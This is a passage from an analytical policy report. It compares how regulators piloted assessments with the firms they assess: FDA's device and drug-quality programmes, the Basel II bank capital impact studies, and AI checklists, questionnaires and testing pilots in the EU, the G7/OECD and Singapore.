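| Kind of change | Software Precertification | Quality Management Maturity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wording or format | FDA replaced part of the site visit with material that companies sent in advance | FDA shortened the protocol and simplified questions and scoring |
| Who or what is covered | FDA extended the planned shorter review to all types of application | Volunteers no longer needed to have had an inspection in the past five years |
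| Evidence required | Companies had to supply measurements as well as explanations | After the first pilots, FDA gave full credit only for answers that sites could substantiate |
| Pass mark or consequence | FDA revised the descriptions of the two levels but did not set scores for reaching them | FDA has set no pass mark |

These changes show no sign that the volunteers weakened either assessment. The complaint about repetition led to changes in wording and length, and both programmes came to require better evidence. However, FDA does not seem to have published the full factory protocol from both before and after the 2024 revision. Without both versions, outsiders can't tell whether the revision removed only duplicate questions or also some that factories found hard to answer well.

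The volunteers also had less reason than companies facing a compulsory test to ask for a lower standard. A bad score had no regulatory consequences for a factory, and the report included free advice. If hospitals start choosing suppliers by their scores, factories may argue much harder about what counts as level 3.

### Why volunteers can be misleading

Selection bias occurs when the people or companies in a study differ from the rest in a way that affects the result. A company that volunteers for an assessment probably expects to do reasonably well, and can spare the staff to take part. An assessment that FDA has adjusted to suit such companies may work badly on others.

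FDA's eligibility rules added to this bias. A factory could volunteer only if its latest inspection had found no problems, or only problems that it could correct voluntarily. This excluded factories with violations serious enough for FDA to take official action, which may be the most likely to cause a shortage. FDA selected for variety, but mainly in the products the factories made.

Suppose one question in the protocol is whether a factory has a backup supplier for every important ingredient. All nine volunteers have one, so the question doesn't distinguish them. They also find it repetitive because they have already described their supply planning, so FDA drops it. If 40 of the next 100 factories have no backup supplier, the shorter protocol could miss a weakness that leads directly to shortages.

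The bias could also make the assessment too harsh. A small factory may manage its risks well but keep few written records because its 30 employees talk to one another every day. If all the volunteers have large quality departments, nobody in the pilot will point out that asking for documents puts such a factory at a disadvantage.

The 2024 scores are somewhat reassuring because two of the nine sites averaged below 3, so the volunteers were not all excellent. But no site scored below 2.2 in any of the five areas, so FDA learned little about how well the protocol would work on a really bad factory.

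How much this bias matters depends on how FDA uses the finished assessment. If it remains voluntary, the factories that take it may resemble those in the pilot. The bias would cause more trouble if buyers began to demand scores from every supplier. Precertification was meant to admit companies that had never sold medical devices, and their measures and habits might have been quite unlike Roche's.

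### Whether the scores predict safety or reliable supply

Neither programme has shown that companies with better assessment results make safer products or supply drugs more reliably. The software pilot could not have shown this, because its appraisals had no fixed criteria and FDA certified nobody. One of FDA's "fundamental premises" was that rigorous development methods result in safe and effective software. This is plausible, but it was the assumption that most needed testing. With enough companies and a common score, FDA could have tested it by comparing the companies' appraisals with the later rates of dangerous faults in their products.

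Maguire and colleagues, who all worked for FDA, cite some indirect evidence from research on drug manufacturers, in which better quality practices went together with more reliable deliveries. But that research did not test the scores from FDA's prototype. A profitable factory might also have both good management and reliable deliveries because it can afford new equipment. If so, improving its score alone would not prevent shortages.

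FDA has so far judged the prototype mainly by whether it distinguishes between sites and gives them useful advice. The 2024 round provides evidence of both. But scores can differ for reasons other than quality management, such as some managers being better at presenting their work to visitors. Citeline's *Quality Management Maturity Scheme Questioned As US FDA Seeks Testers* reports that industry groups questioned the programme's direction and pointed to newer ways of predicting quality and reliability.

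Nine sites are too few to establish that the scores predict shortages, even if they do. Suppose each of four low-scoring sites has a 30% chance of causing a shortage in a given year, and each of five high-scoring sites has a 10% chance. Although each low scorer is three times as likely to cause a shortage, there is about a 43% chance that the low scorers together will cause no more shortages that year than the high scorers.

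FDA could better test whether the scores predict performance by recording each site's score and then counting its shortages, recalls and late deliveries over several years. It would need many more factories, preferably including some that had not volunteered. Even if the second and third rounds each included nine new sites, only 27 would have gone through the prototype. FDA also encourages each site to fix at least one weakness after its assessment, which would help patients but could make a low score look like a poor predictor of later problems.

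## Bank capital rules: trial calculations by the banks

A bank that looks risky under capital rules needs more capital, whereas a drug factory loses nothing if it gets a low score in FDA's voluntary assessment. Capital is the part of a bank's funding, mostly from shareholders, that absorbs losses before depositors or the deposit insurance fund lose anything. A bank with $8 of capital for every $100 it has lent can lose $8 of each $100 and still repay its depositors. Because the minimum is a number, it is easier than with a checklist to tell whether a change has made the rules stricter.

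### How Basel II used the banks' own estimates

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and bank supervisors, agreed on its first international capital standard in 1988. Under this standard, later called Basel I, a bank generally needed $8 of capital for every $100 it lent to a company, however likely the company was to repay. Federal Reserve staff thought this encouraged banks to get rid of safe loans and keep risky ones, according to a memo that Governor Kroszner circulated in *Implementation of Advanced Capital Adequacy Framework (Basel II Draft Final Rule)* (2007).

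Basel II, published in 2004, let large banks use their own risk models to calculate their required capital if their supervisors approved. For each loan or group of similar loans, the bank estimates how likely the borrower is to default within a year, how much the borrower would then owe, and what share of that the bank would lose. It then puts these estimates, which are the most important inputs, into a formula written by the supervisors.

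The table is based on a $100 business loan with two and a half years to run. The bank expects to lose 40% of the money if the borrower defaults. Only one year in 1,000 should be worse than an "extremely bad year". The capital amounts in the last row match those in *Key Aspects of the Proposed Rule on Risk-Based Capital Standards*, a guide by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits.

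| Step | Bank estimates a 1% default rate | Bank estimates a 0.5% default rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of such loans that default in an extremely bad year | 14.0% | 9.8% |
| Loss per $100 lent in that year | $5.61 | $3.91 |
| Loss after subtracting the average year's loss, which reserves should cover | $5.21 | $3.71 |
| Required capital, after an increase for the length of the loan | $6.56 | $4.95 |

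Halving the estimated default rate cuts the required capital by about a quarter, from $65.6 million to $49.5 million on $1 billion of such loans. That is reasonable if the borrowers really are safer, but otherwise the bank has $16.1 million less to absorb the same losses. The estimated loss on each default matters even more, because cutting it from 40% to 20% halves the required capital.

### The fourth US impact study

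In a quantitative impact study, banks pilot a draft capital formula by applying it to their existing loans and reporting how much capital they would need. Regulators can then add up the banks' results.

The four US banking agencies began their fourth study, QIS-4, in October 2004. Its purpose, according to the Federal Reserve's *Introduction to QIS-4 Survey Package*, was to learn how the new approach might affect required capital across the industry, at each institution and for each type of loan. Twenty-six banking organisations, which held more than 57% of US banking assets, returned a workbook of figures and a questionnaire about their methods. They did so on a "best-efforts" basis, and the agencies did not supervise the calculations.

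The Federal Reserve's *Summary Findings of the Fourth Quantitative Impact Study* (2006) reported that total required capital would fall by 15.5% compared with the existing rules. The median bank's fall was larger, at 26%, because some of the biggest banks had smaller reductions. The previous study, in 2002, had shown a fall of only about 6% for American banks.

The results also varied widely. The FDIC's *Basel II and the Potential Effect on Insured Institutions* (2005) gives a range from a 47% fall at one institution to a 55% rise at another. Some of this variation was to be expected, because banks had different mixes of loans and the new formula treated each kind of lending very differently. Across the 26 organisations, requirements fell by 61% for ordinary mortgages and 74% for home equity loans, but rose by 66% for credit cards.

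The agencies compared the banks' figures for the same loans to separate real differences in risk from differences in measurement. In *Development of the New Basel Capital Accords*, his Senate testimony as FDIC chairman, Powell (2005) reported that banks had given identical mortgages risk weights from 5% to 80%. A bank multiplies the risk weight by 8% to get the required capital, so one bank would have needed $0.40 per $100 lent and another $6.40. For a sample of large business loans that several banks shared, the requirements ranged from 30% below one benchmark bank's to 190% above.

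The trial calculations revealed a problem that nobody could have found by reading the draft. The formula gives the same result for any two banks that enter the same numbers, but the banks entered different ones. Only a few had allowed for the heavier losses that come with defaults in a recession, and only for some of their loans. Many had too few years of data. Even banks that followed the instructions could choose different data and methods.

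It was less clear how much of the overall fall would last. The economy was strong in 2004, which made borrowers look safe, and the agencies thought requirements for some types of loan could move by 20% or more over an economic cycle. The missing recession losses also made the requirements look too low. But few banks could identify all the collateral and guarantees that would have reduced their requirements, and some made cautious guesses where they lacked data. The agencies jointly concluded that they could not tell whether the study overstated or understated the capital that banks would eventually need.

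The FDIC was more pessimistic. Powell argued that much of the fall was built into the formulas, so better data would not remove it. He also argued that the banks' estimates had on average been more cautious than the rules required. If they had, requirements could fall even further once Basel II was in force.

One possible reason for caution is that banks have different incentives in a trial and in normal use. The Basel Committee had used the previous study to set a multiplier of 1.06, which raised credit-risk requirements by 6% to keep total capital roughly unchanged. A bank that exaggerated its requirement in a trial could therefore help to bring about a softer formula, then benefit from low estimates once the formula was in use. Powell did not accuse the banks of doing this, and a shortage of data is a simpler explanation. But regulators who use firms' trial results to set a standard should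 check them for bias in both directions.

### Limits on how far capital could fall

Powell told the Senate that all the agencies considered the results unacceptable. In September 2005 they announced a one-year delay and a three-year transition with floors on each bank's requirement. A bank would need at least 95% of the capital that the old rules required in its first year under Basel II, 90% in its second and 85% in its third. If a bank needed $10 billion under the old rules and its models calculated a requirement of $7 billion, it would still have to hold $9.5 billion, $9 billion and $8.5 billion in those three years.

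The agencies also kept the leverage ratio, which sets minimum capital as a share of total assets, regardless of their risk. The FDIC had estimated how many of the 26 organisations would fall below the level defined in US law as "adequately capitalized" if they held only the minimum capital required by the risk-based rules. The estimate was three under the old rules and 17 under Basel II.

In the detailed proposal of September 2006, the agencies added that they would treat a 10% fall in total required capital, before the floors were applied, as a reason to change the framework. They received about 90 comments from banks, trade associations and others. Commenters supported the move to risk-based requirements but objected to many of the safeguards. Readers can compare some of these objections with the final rule, published in the Federal Register as *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (2007).

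| What commenters wanted | What the agencies did |
| --- | --- |
| No leverage ratio | Kept it |
| Looser floors for a shorter period | Kept the floors at 95%, 90% and 85% |
| No 10% limit on the total fall | Dropped the limit |
| The international definition of default for business loans | Adopted it |
| No add-on formula for losses in a downturn | Dropped the formula |
| Lower requirements for loans to small businesses | Refused |

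The banks had a reasonable argument against the 10% limit. No bank could control the total, and a few banks that moved into safer lending could have triggered a penalty for all of them. But dropping the limit also removed the only figure at which the agencies had said they would act. The agencies instead promised to study the new rules after the second transition year, under an agreement announced in the Federal Reserve's *Banking Agencies Reach Agreement on Basel II Implementation* (2007). If they found serious faults that they could not fix with their existing powers, banks would remain subject to the 85% floor until the agencies had changed the rules. Any agency that disagreed could still release its own banks from the floor after publishing its reasons.

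The add-on formula got less attention, although it addressed a weakness that QIS-4 had exposed. Under the proposal, a bank that could not reliably estimate its losses in a downturn had to raise its estimate of average losses using the formula. *Risk-Based Capital* (2007), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, gives an example in which an average loss of 31.6% becomes about 37.1%. Required capital rises in proportion to this estimate, so the bank would have needed about 17% more. Commenters objected to the formula and to the separate estimate of average losses behind it, partly because neither was in the international agreement. Dropping both simplified the rule. Banks still had to allow for downturns, but they no longer had a fixed fallback if their own estimates were poor.

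Opinion was divided on the leverage ratio. GAO calculated that it could require more capital than Basel II for many of the safest mortgages and business loans. Some banks complained that they would gain nothing from choosing safer loans or managing risk better. This is a real drawback of a crude rule, but the ratio is easy to check, and a bank can't lower the requirement by making more optimistic estimates.

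The study gave regulators evidence for the floors and helped the banks estimate how much extra capital each safeguard might require them to hold. Officials at some banks told GAO that they did not expect their total requirements to differ much from their QIS-4 results if economic conditions were similar.

### Whether large banks shaped Basel II

The American comments came after the Basel Committee had decided to let banks use their own models. Researchers disagree about how much the banks influenced the Committee's negotiations.

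The political scientist Ranjit Lall blames large international banks for much of what went wrong with the Basel capital rules. In *From failure to failure*, Lall (2012) argues that even Basel III, the standard that followed the financial crisis, fell far short of its creators' aims. In a related book chapter, Lall attributes Basel II's failure to regulatory capture, arguing that the large banks manipulated its provisions at the expense of smaller competitors and financial stability. Lall (2014) examines the Basel II and Basel III negotiations, focusing on conflicts within the banking industry.

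In 2012, Kevin Young, another political scientist, reached a more cautious conclusion about the lobbying over Basel II. Young found that banks had extensive access to the Committee but much less consistent success in getting the rules they wanted.

The American record fits parts of both accounts. The agencies rejected several of the industry's main requests, as Young's work would suggest. But a count of rejected requests leaves out the decision to use banks' models, which commenters did not contest because they already supported it. Lall's point about smaller competitors also has some support. Small American banks feared losing mortgage business to large banks with lower capital requirements, and the agencies drafted separate rules partly to reduce that disadvantage.

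### Modelled risk and actual defaults in Germany

QIS-4 showed that banks could assign very different risks to the same loan, but researchers could not tell which estimates were right without seeing which borrowers defaulted.

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, used data on individual loans in Germany, where banks introduced the new approach at different times. They found that banks systematically underreported risk. In a working-paper version, they reported that actual default rates exceeded the banks' estimates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. As in the earlier example, a bank that estimates a 0.5% default rate for business loans that actually default at 1% holds $4.95 of capital per $100 lent instead of $6.56.

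A recession can make an honest forecast look too optimistic, so the gap alone does not prove that banks manipulated their models. Two other findings make an innocent explanation less likely. Banks that stood to gain more from underreporting did more of it. An earlier version of *The limits of model-based regulation* also reports that loans made under the new approach had higher default rates and lower risk weights, yet banks charged higher interest on them. This suggests the banks knew these loans were riskier than their regulatory estimates implied.

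The researchers also found that large banks benefited at the expense of smaller ones. This is consistent with Lall's account of who gained, but it does not show that large banks wrote the rules to achieve this.

### Later limits on internal models

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Implementation of the Basel Capital Regulatory Framework* describes the Collins Amendment, which Congress passed after the financial crisis as part of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. The amendment established minimum capital and leverage requirements for American banks and their holding companies. In 2011, US regulators used it to replace the three temporary floors with a permanent one, so a large bank's models could no longer lower its capital requirement below the one for banks in general.

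In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on an international floor for risk-weighted assets, the total from which supervisors derive a bank's required capital. Once countries have fully phased in the floor, the total for a bank that uses its own models must be at least 72.5% of what the standard method would give. The Committee also stopped banks from using their own estimates of how much they would lose when large companies default on loans.

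In *Model-Based Capital Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2025) conclude that large banks often used their freedom in modelling to reduce their capital. They go further towards simple rules, recommending frameworks such as leverage ratios, together with strong capital standards.

The EU began applying the international floor in 2025 and is raising it in steps, to 55% of the standard method's result in 2026 and 72.5% in 2030. Suppose a European bank would need $10 billion of capital under the standard method but only $6 billion according to its models. The 2026 floor is $5.5 billion, so the bank can still use the $6 billion figure. By 2030, it will need $7.25 billion.

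## AI checklists and questionnaires piloted with companies

Organisers of AI assessments have also asked companies to try out drafts, but they cannot compare the companies' answers as easily as US regulators compared banks' estimates for the same loans. A pilot may show that companies understand a question and have the information to answer it, but the question could still be useless if a company with a dangerous system can give the same answer as a company with a safe one.

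### The EU's checklist for trustworthy AI

In April 2019, the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI presented ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, together with a draft checklist. The group advised the European Commission and included members from universities, civil society groups and companies, including Google, IBM and SAP. The industry therefore helped write the checklist as well as try it out.

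The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* gives the seven requirements that the checklist covers:

- human agency and oversight;
- technical robustness and safety;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- environmental and societal well-being;
- accountability.

The pilot ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019 and involved more than 350 participants, according to the European Commission's *Pilot the Assessment List of the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. Participants could register for an online survey or share good practices through the European AI Alliance, a discussion forum. Some organisations also volunteered for in-depth interviews. DataEthics' *New Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* reports fifty interviews with selected companies and two questionnaires, one for technical participants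 and one for non-technical participants.

The total of 350 is a poor guide to how thoroughly companies tried out the list, because someone who posted one suggestion on the forum may count as much as a company that spent a week applying every question to a product. The interviews were probably more useful than you would expect from their number, because an interviewer can notice when a company has confidently answered a question it misread.

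The Commission reported that it had learned more from the feedback about how an organisation could use the list internally and where the list needed tailoring to particular uses of AI. A hospital that uses software to detect tumours, for example, has different problems from a music service that recommends songs.

The expert group presented the final list in July 2020, along with a web version. The web format should have made the list easier to use, but that doesn't establish whether the revision also changed the evidence a company needs. The Commission's summary of the pilot doesn't link any changes to the participants who requested them.

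Companies had little reason to dispute the pass mark, because they use the list to assess themselves. The European Commission also states that the list creates no legal rights or obligations, and that the guidelines do not explain how to comply with existing law. A company could therefore complete the list and still run an unlawful system. The EU later imposed binding duties on developers of general-purpose models through a different process.

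Research on how well the final list works has been patchy. Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham note in *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* that earlier studies focused mainly on specific applications. Such studies can show that the list suits one field, but a question that makes sense to hospital staff might still confuse staff at a bank.

### The G7's questionnaire for AI developers

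In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI systems. The code, which came out of talks known as the Hiroshima AI Process, contains 11 actions, such as identifying risks before release and publicly reporting a system's limitations. The G7 then asked the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, for a way to monitor whether companies were following the code.

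The OECD (2024) says it drafted a questionnaire with input from leading AI developers. Ema, Kudo and Jitsuzumi (2025), in *Preliminary Insights and Recommendations for HAIP Reporting Framework*, list 17 organisations that helped shape it, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and the non-profit SaferAI.

Twenty organisations from ten countries tried out the OECD's draft *Reporting Framework for the International Code of Conduct* (2024) in the summer of 2024. They included start-ups, global technology companies, universities and firms that audit AI. The draft had boxes for feedback on whether the questions were clear, how easy they were to answer and how long the answers took.

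The OECD kept the pilot answers confidential so that participants would be candid, but its *Towards a Hiroshima Artificial Intelligence Process Code of Conduct Reporting Framework* (2024) lists how many organisations made each request. The table compares the requests with what happened after the questionnaire launched in February 2025.

| Request | Organisations | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
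| Merge repetitive questions | 14 | The OECD grouped the questions under seven themes instead of 11 actions |
| Allow more flexible formatting, such as bullet points or links | 13 | A third of the first 24 reports relied heavily on links |
| Give clearer instructions, including word limits and examples | 12 | The OECD set no page limit, and reports ran from 9 to 60 pages |
| Explain terms such as "unreasonable risks" | 9 | The questionnaire still asked companies how they defined such risks |
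| Align the questionnaire with other voluntary schemes | 6 | The OECD designed it to fit with several of them |
| Explain how the OECD would use and share the answers | 6 | The OECD publishes them in full |

As written, nearly all of these requests are about usability, and none is openly for a lower standard. But some requests about format can affect the evidence. For example, a link to a company's safety policy saves everyone from reading the same text twice, but it also lets the company point to a 40-page document without answering the question, and the company can change that document later.

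Four of the organisations that asked how their answers would be used were concerned about disclosing confidential or commercially sensitive information. The OECD told companies to leave such information out of their reports. This was probably unavoidable for a public, voluntary questionnaire, but it also gives a company a respectable reason to omit an embarrassing test result.

The questions on testing also changed. The draft asked companies to describe their red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, and, separately, their "independent external tests". The launched version, the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, asks more broadly how a company conducts "testing (e.g., red-teaming)". The new question is quicker to answer, but a company could answer it by describing only its own red team, so the OECD needs another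 question to find out what outsiders tested.

According to the OECD's *How the G7's new AI reporting framework could shape the future* (2025), thirteen companies had already pledged to complete the questionnaire when it launched. They included the major AI model developers Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which all filed reports in 2025. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, Amazon's 23, Google's 28, OpenAI's 30 and Microsoft's 60.

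Developers can help to shape the HAIP questionnaire and then decline to answer it. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *The HAIP Reporting Framework*, found that fewer than half of the 17 organisations that had helped to shape it submitted a report. Meta and Mistral AI had both helped, but neither was among the 24 organisations that had filed by late November 2025.

### How far readers can compare the answers

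The organisations behind the 24 reports included the large developers, Japanese telecommunications companies, a preparatory school in South Korea and three businesses with fewer than ten employees. The OECD wanted wide participation and left most questions open-ended so that such different organisations could all reply.

As a result, organisations answered the same questions about different things. Bogen and colleagues found that 13 reports described practices across a whole company, 10 mixed company policies with details of particular models, and one concentrated on models. Eight organisations wrote mainly as developers of AI and six mainly as users of other companies' systems, while the rest took a mixed or different approach. A customer comparing how thoroughly two developers tested their latest models would often find a general policy in one report and a link in the other.

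Hersey (2025) reports in *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'?* that the OECD itself found wide variation among 20 submissions, partly because the form was unstructured. Ema and colleagues interviewed staff from 11 of the first 19 organisations to file, and many found the purpose of some questions unclear or did not know how much detail to give. Some suggested a word or page limit, which pilot participants had requested a year earlier.

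Even detailed reports were hard to check. Bogen and colleagues found that most organisations did not clearly distinguish safeguards already in use from those they were planning or piloting. The EDPB's draft privacy template would prevent this by requiring a label for each safeguard. Organisations also described their red-teaming and safety evaluations but rarely gave figures, such as error rates, that would show how well these had worked.

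The wording of the questions was partly to blame. Many took the form "Does your organization do X?", which a company can answer yes to without explaining how well it does X. Bogen and colleagues suggest follow-up questions, for example about who can make decisions on a high-risk system and whether the safety team is independent of the product team. These would hold companies to a stricter standard of evidence, but the researchers warn that too much detail could discourage small companies from taking part.

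The OECD checks that an organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has supplied working links, but it "will not assess or verify the substance" of the answers, according to its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Organisations must attest that their information is accurate, and the OECD may remove them from its list if the information proves false. Being listed does not mean that the OECD endorses an organisation or certifies its compliance.

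Some companies did not want closer comparison. At a meeting in Tokyo in June 2025, Ema and colleagues presented possible criteria for judging the reports and a sample ranking, and some participants strongly objected. The researchers concluded that simple scores could discourage companies from reporting at all, and that any evaluation should consider each organisation's industry and culture.

That is a serious concern for a voluntary scheme, because the companies with the lowest scores could leave. But Bogen and colleagues point out that without comparison, a company with excellent safeguards gets little credit for them, and that companies may resist comparison because it would expose their weaknesses. The objections in Tokyo fit either explanation. The pilot could not have shown which is correct, because its participants knew that nobody outside would see their answers.

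On 28 May 2026, the OECD launched version 2.0 after another pilot, with organisations from seven countries. The OECD (2026) describes it as simpler and more structured, particularly for small businesses. The new version also distinguishes between organisations that develop models, build applications and use them, so that each can focus on the relevant questions. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral AI.

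The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* offers tick-boxes for common practices, such as consulting outside experts about categories of risk. These will help readers compare which practices companies claim to follow, but not how well they follow them. The framework also contains a more pointed question about the thresholds at which an organisation would consider a severe risk "unreasonable". In 2024, nine organisations had asked the OECD to explain such terms. The new question instead requires companies to explain their own thresholds, so readers will learn more, but each company still decides where to set them.

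### Singapore's tests of working AI applications

In February 2025, Singapore took a different approach by having outside specialists test real applications. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, organised the Global AI Assurance Pilot. It matched 17 organisations that used or sold AI applications with 16 firms that specialised in testing or supported the work. About half of the 33 participants were based in Singapore.

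The AI Verify Foundation (2025) required each application to use at least one large language model, the technology behind chatbots, or a similar model that also handles images or sound. The application had to be in use or intended for use, and the tester had to come from outside the organisation that had built or deployed it. The tests covered the whole application, not just the model. An airport chatbot can give a wrong answer because someone has loaded last year's list of shops, even if the model works well.

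Most of the applications were tools for staff, and five were for the public. The applications included a hospital's tool for summarising medical reports, a bank's email generator and the virtual assistant at Changi Airport. Each organisation decided which risks mattered most to it, then chose some of those for testing. This kept the tests relevant, but it let an organisation leave out a risk it had overlooked or preferred not to examine. The organisations had volunteered, so they may have been better prepared than most, as in FDA's pilots.

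Changi General Hospital's case shows how an outside tester can improve a measurement. The hospital's application extracted facts from a patient's reports and used medical guidelines to recommend follow-up checks. Testers would usually compare the final text with a correct answer from a medical expert. The testing firm, Softserve, also compared the extracted facts with the expert's version and worked out which recommendation those facts should lead to under the guidelines.

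These checks help locate mistakes. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, the fault lies in how the application uses the guidelines. The AI Verify Foundation also warns against giving every fact equal weight. A colonoscopy summary that gets nine of ten facts right but states the wrong number of polyps would score 90%, even though that error could leave the patient without the follow-up they need.

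The hardest part was finding suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 pairs reported as a problem. Few organisations had enough historical records, and some records needed new labels or had to have names removed. Testers rarely used standard public tests, except to look for general problems such as offensive content, because those tests don't cover things like a particular bank's internal rules. More often they wrote their own test cases or simulated unusual users.

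Fourteen testers used a language model to judge the answers, and experts reviewed at least some results in 13 cases. An automated judge can mark thousands of answers cheaply, but it can make mistakes that nobody notices. The AI Verify Foundation therefore recommended checking its judgments against those of human experts.

Most testers ran only a few hundred test cases, partly because deciding what to test took up much of the time. Whether that is enough depends on how rare the fault is. If an application fails on 1% of prompts, 300 random prompts have about a 95% chance of producing at least one failure. If it fails on 0.01%, the chance is about 3%.

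In a guest article in the Foundation's report, Safeer Mohiuddin of the testing firm Guardrails AI wrote that testers need about 10,000 prompts to catch, with 99.99% confidence, a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. They would need about 92,000, because 10,000 prompts have only about a 63% chance of producing even one such failure. Two of the testing firms ran tens or hundreds of thousands of cases, which could be enough to catch a failure this rare if the prompts were varied and realistic.

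### From the pilot to Singapore's testing guidance

Participants wanted common standards for choosing tests, running them and interpreting the results. The AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* sums up one aim as "same system, two testers = same outcome". Some also wanted official accreditation for testing firms. Accreditation could give customers more confidence, but it would also help the accredited firms win business, including some that had taken part in the pilot.

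Their concern about consistency was justified, because testers can use the same word for different measurements. The Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", which can mean that the source material supports an answer or only that it doesn't contradict the answer. If an airport chatbot tells a passenger that a lounge has showers, and the airport's documents don't mention showers, the answer passes only under the second definition.

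IMDA used the pilot to help prepare a guide to testing applications built on language models. The draft covered four risks: invented facts, undesirable content, disclosure of private data, and prompts designed to make an application misbehave. IMDA then consulted the public, received feedback from more than 60 companies and held workshops with industry. In January 2026 it published version 1.0, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*, as a set of voluntary guidelines.

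In July 2025, the organisers made the pilot a permanent programme. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists the risks that the programme's testers consider, which are drawn from the Starter Kit. Besides the four in the draft, they include effects on health and safety, a lack of human oversight, and breaches of regulations. The guidance therefore seems to have become broader after companies commented on it. This changes what testers look for but doesn't set a minimum score. The programme gives no regulatory approval, so an application that does badly faces no official penalty.

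### Whether good and bad systems would get different results

The EU and OECD pilots mainly tested whether organisations could use the questions. Their published findings cover issues such as clarity, repetition and tailoring, and neither organiser reported comparing the answers with how the AI systems behaved. Testers in Singapore's pilot went further by running the applications and judging the output. A hospital could learn this way that its summaries were wrong, which it might never have learned from a questionnaire about its testing policy.

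Singapore's pilot did not establish that the tests could reliably distinguish good applications from bad ones. IMDA and the Foundation studied how participants had designed and carried out the tests, but "sought no access to the actual results". Two applications had more than one testing firm, but at Changi Airport one firm tried to provoke harmful content while the other simulated a wide range of passengers, so their results could not show whether two testers would agree about the same fault.

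The OECD's 2024 draft asked whether an organisation had mechanisms for outsiders to report incidents and vulnerabilities. A company with a team that investigates every report within a day could truthfully answer yes, and so could a company with an email address that nobody checks. Both would tell the organisers of a pilot that the question was clear and took two minutes, so the pilot would not reveal that the question fails to distinguish between them.

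To test whether the question is informative, the organisers could agree with both companies to send each one 20 harmless test reports at unannounced times. If the first company dealt with 19 and the second with none, a yes answer would not be enough. The OECD could then ask how many reports a company had received in the past year and how quickly it had investigated them. Companies might find those figures harder to produce than a yes, but readers could compare them.

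Singapore could run a similar check by making two copies of a chatbot, adding known faults to one, and giving both to several testers without telling them which was which. If some testers gave the faulty copy a better result, IMDA would know that those testers needed better methods before anyone accredited them. The organisers would have to see the results, and companies may have feared this when they joined the pilot. The organisers could avoid that problem by building the chatbot themselves, so that no company's product was being tested.

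## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The EU's AI Act, unlike its voluntary checklist for trustworthy AI, puts binding duties on developers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The code of practice for these models, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they meet those duties. A developer that doesn't sign the code must still obey the law and show in some other way that it does.

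Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Developers of the most advanced models, which the Act calls models with "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

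The Act gives little detail on how to do any of this. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that the rules on general-purpose AI are relatively underspecified because the topic was added to the legislation late. The code therefore determines much of what "evaluate" means in practice, so companies had good reason to care about its wording.

### Who wrote the code

Independent experts wrote the code, unlike the EU's radio-tag framework, which industry groups wrote. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models, chose 13 chairs and vice-chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) lists having no financial interests as one of the selection criteria.

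The chairs led four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and company governance. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) reports that more than 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including developers, academics, copyright holders and civil society groups. Participants could attend meetings and comment in writing on each draft. Developers also had separate workshops with the chairs. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) records one on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out.

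The chairs received 427 submissions before they published the first draft and 354 in response to it. Participants had only two weeks to comment on the first draft and just under four, over Christmas, to comment on the second. A company with a policy department could manage this more easily than a small charity. The chairs were short of time too, and warned that they might not yet have got to passages left unchanged in the second draft.

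The code covers evaluation in its safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk. The chairs assumed that the chapter would cover between five and 15 companies. In a statement published with the final text (available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*), they warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold or find another way to limit the chapter to the most advanced models. Who has to do these evaluations therefore depends on the Commission as well as the code.

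### Which risks developers must assess

Each version of the code lists risks that every developer covered by the chapter must assess.

| Version | Risks on the list | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | |
| December 2024 | Five: automated AI research became part of "loss of human oversight" | Clearer, but looser on manipulation |
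| March 2025 | Four: discrimination came off the list | Looser |
| July 2025 | The same four, with fuller definitions and a set process for finding other risks | Clearer |

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) defined manipulation broadly enough to include loss of trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". A chatbot that gave millions of pupils the same simplistic account of a war might have met that definition. The second draft limited the risk to large-scale, harmful manipulation that depends on a model's advanced capabilities, such as a sophisticated campaign to influence an election.

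*Safety and Security Framework*, a template for company policies from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, appears to follow the third draft. It reflects that draft's list, with headings for cyber offence, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation but none for discrimination.

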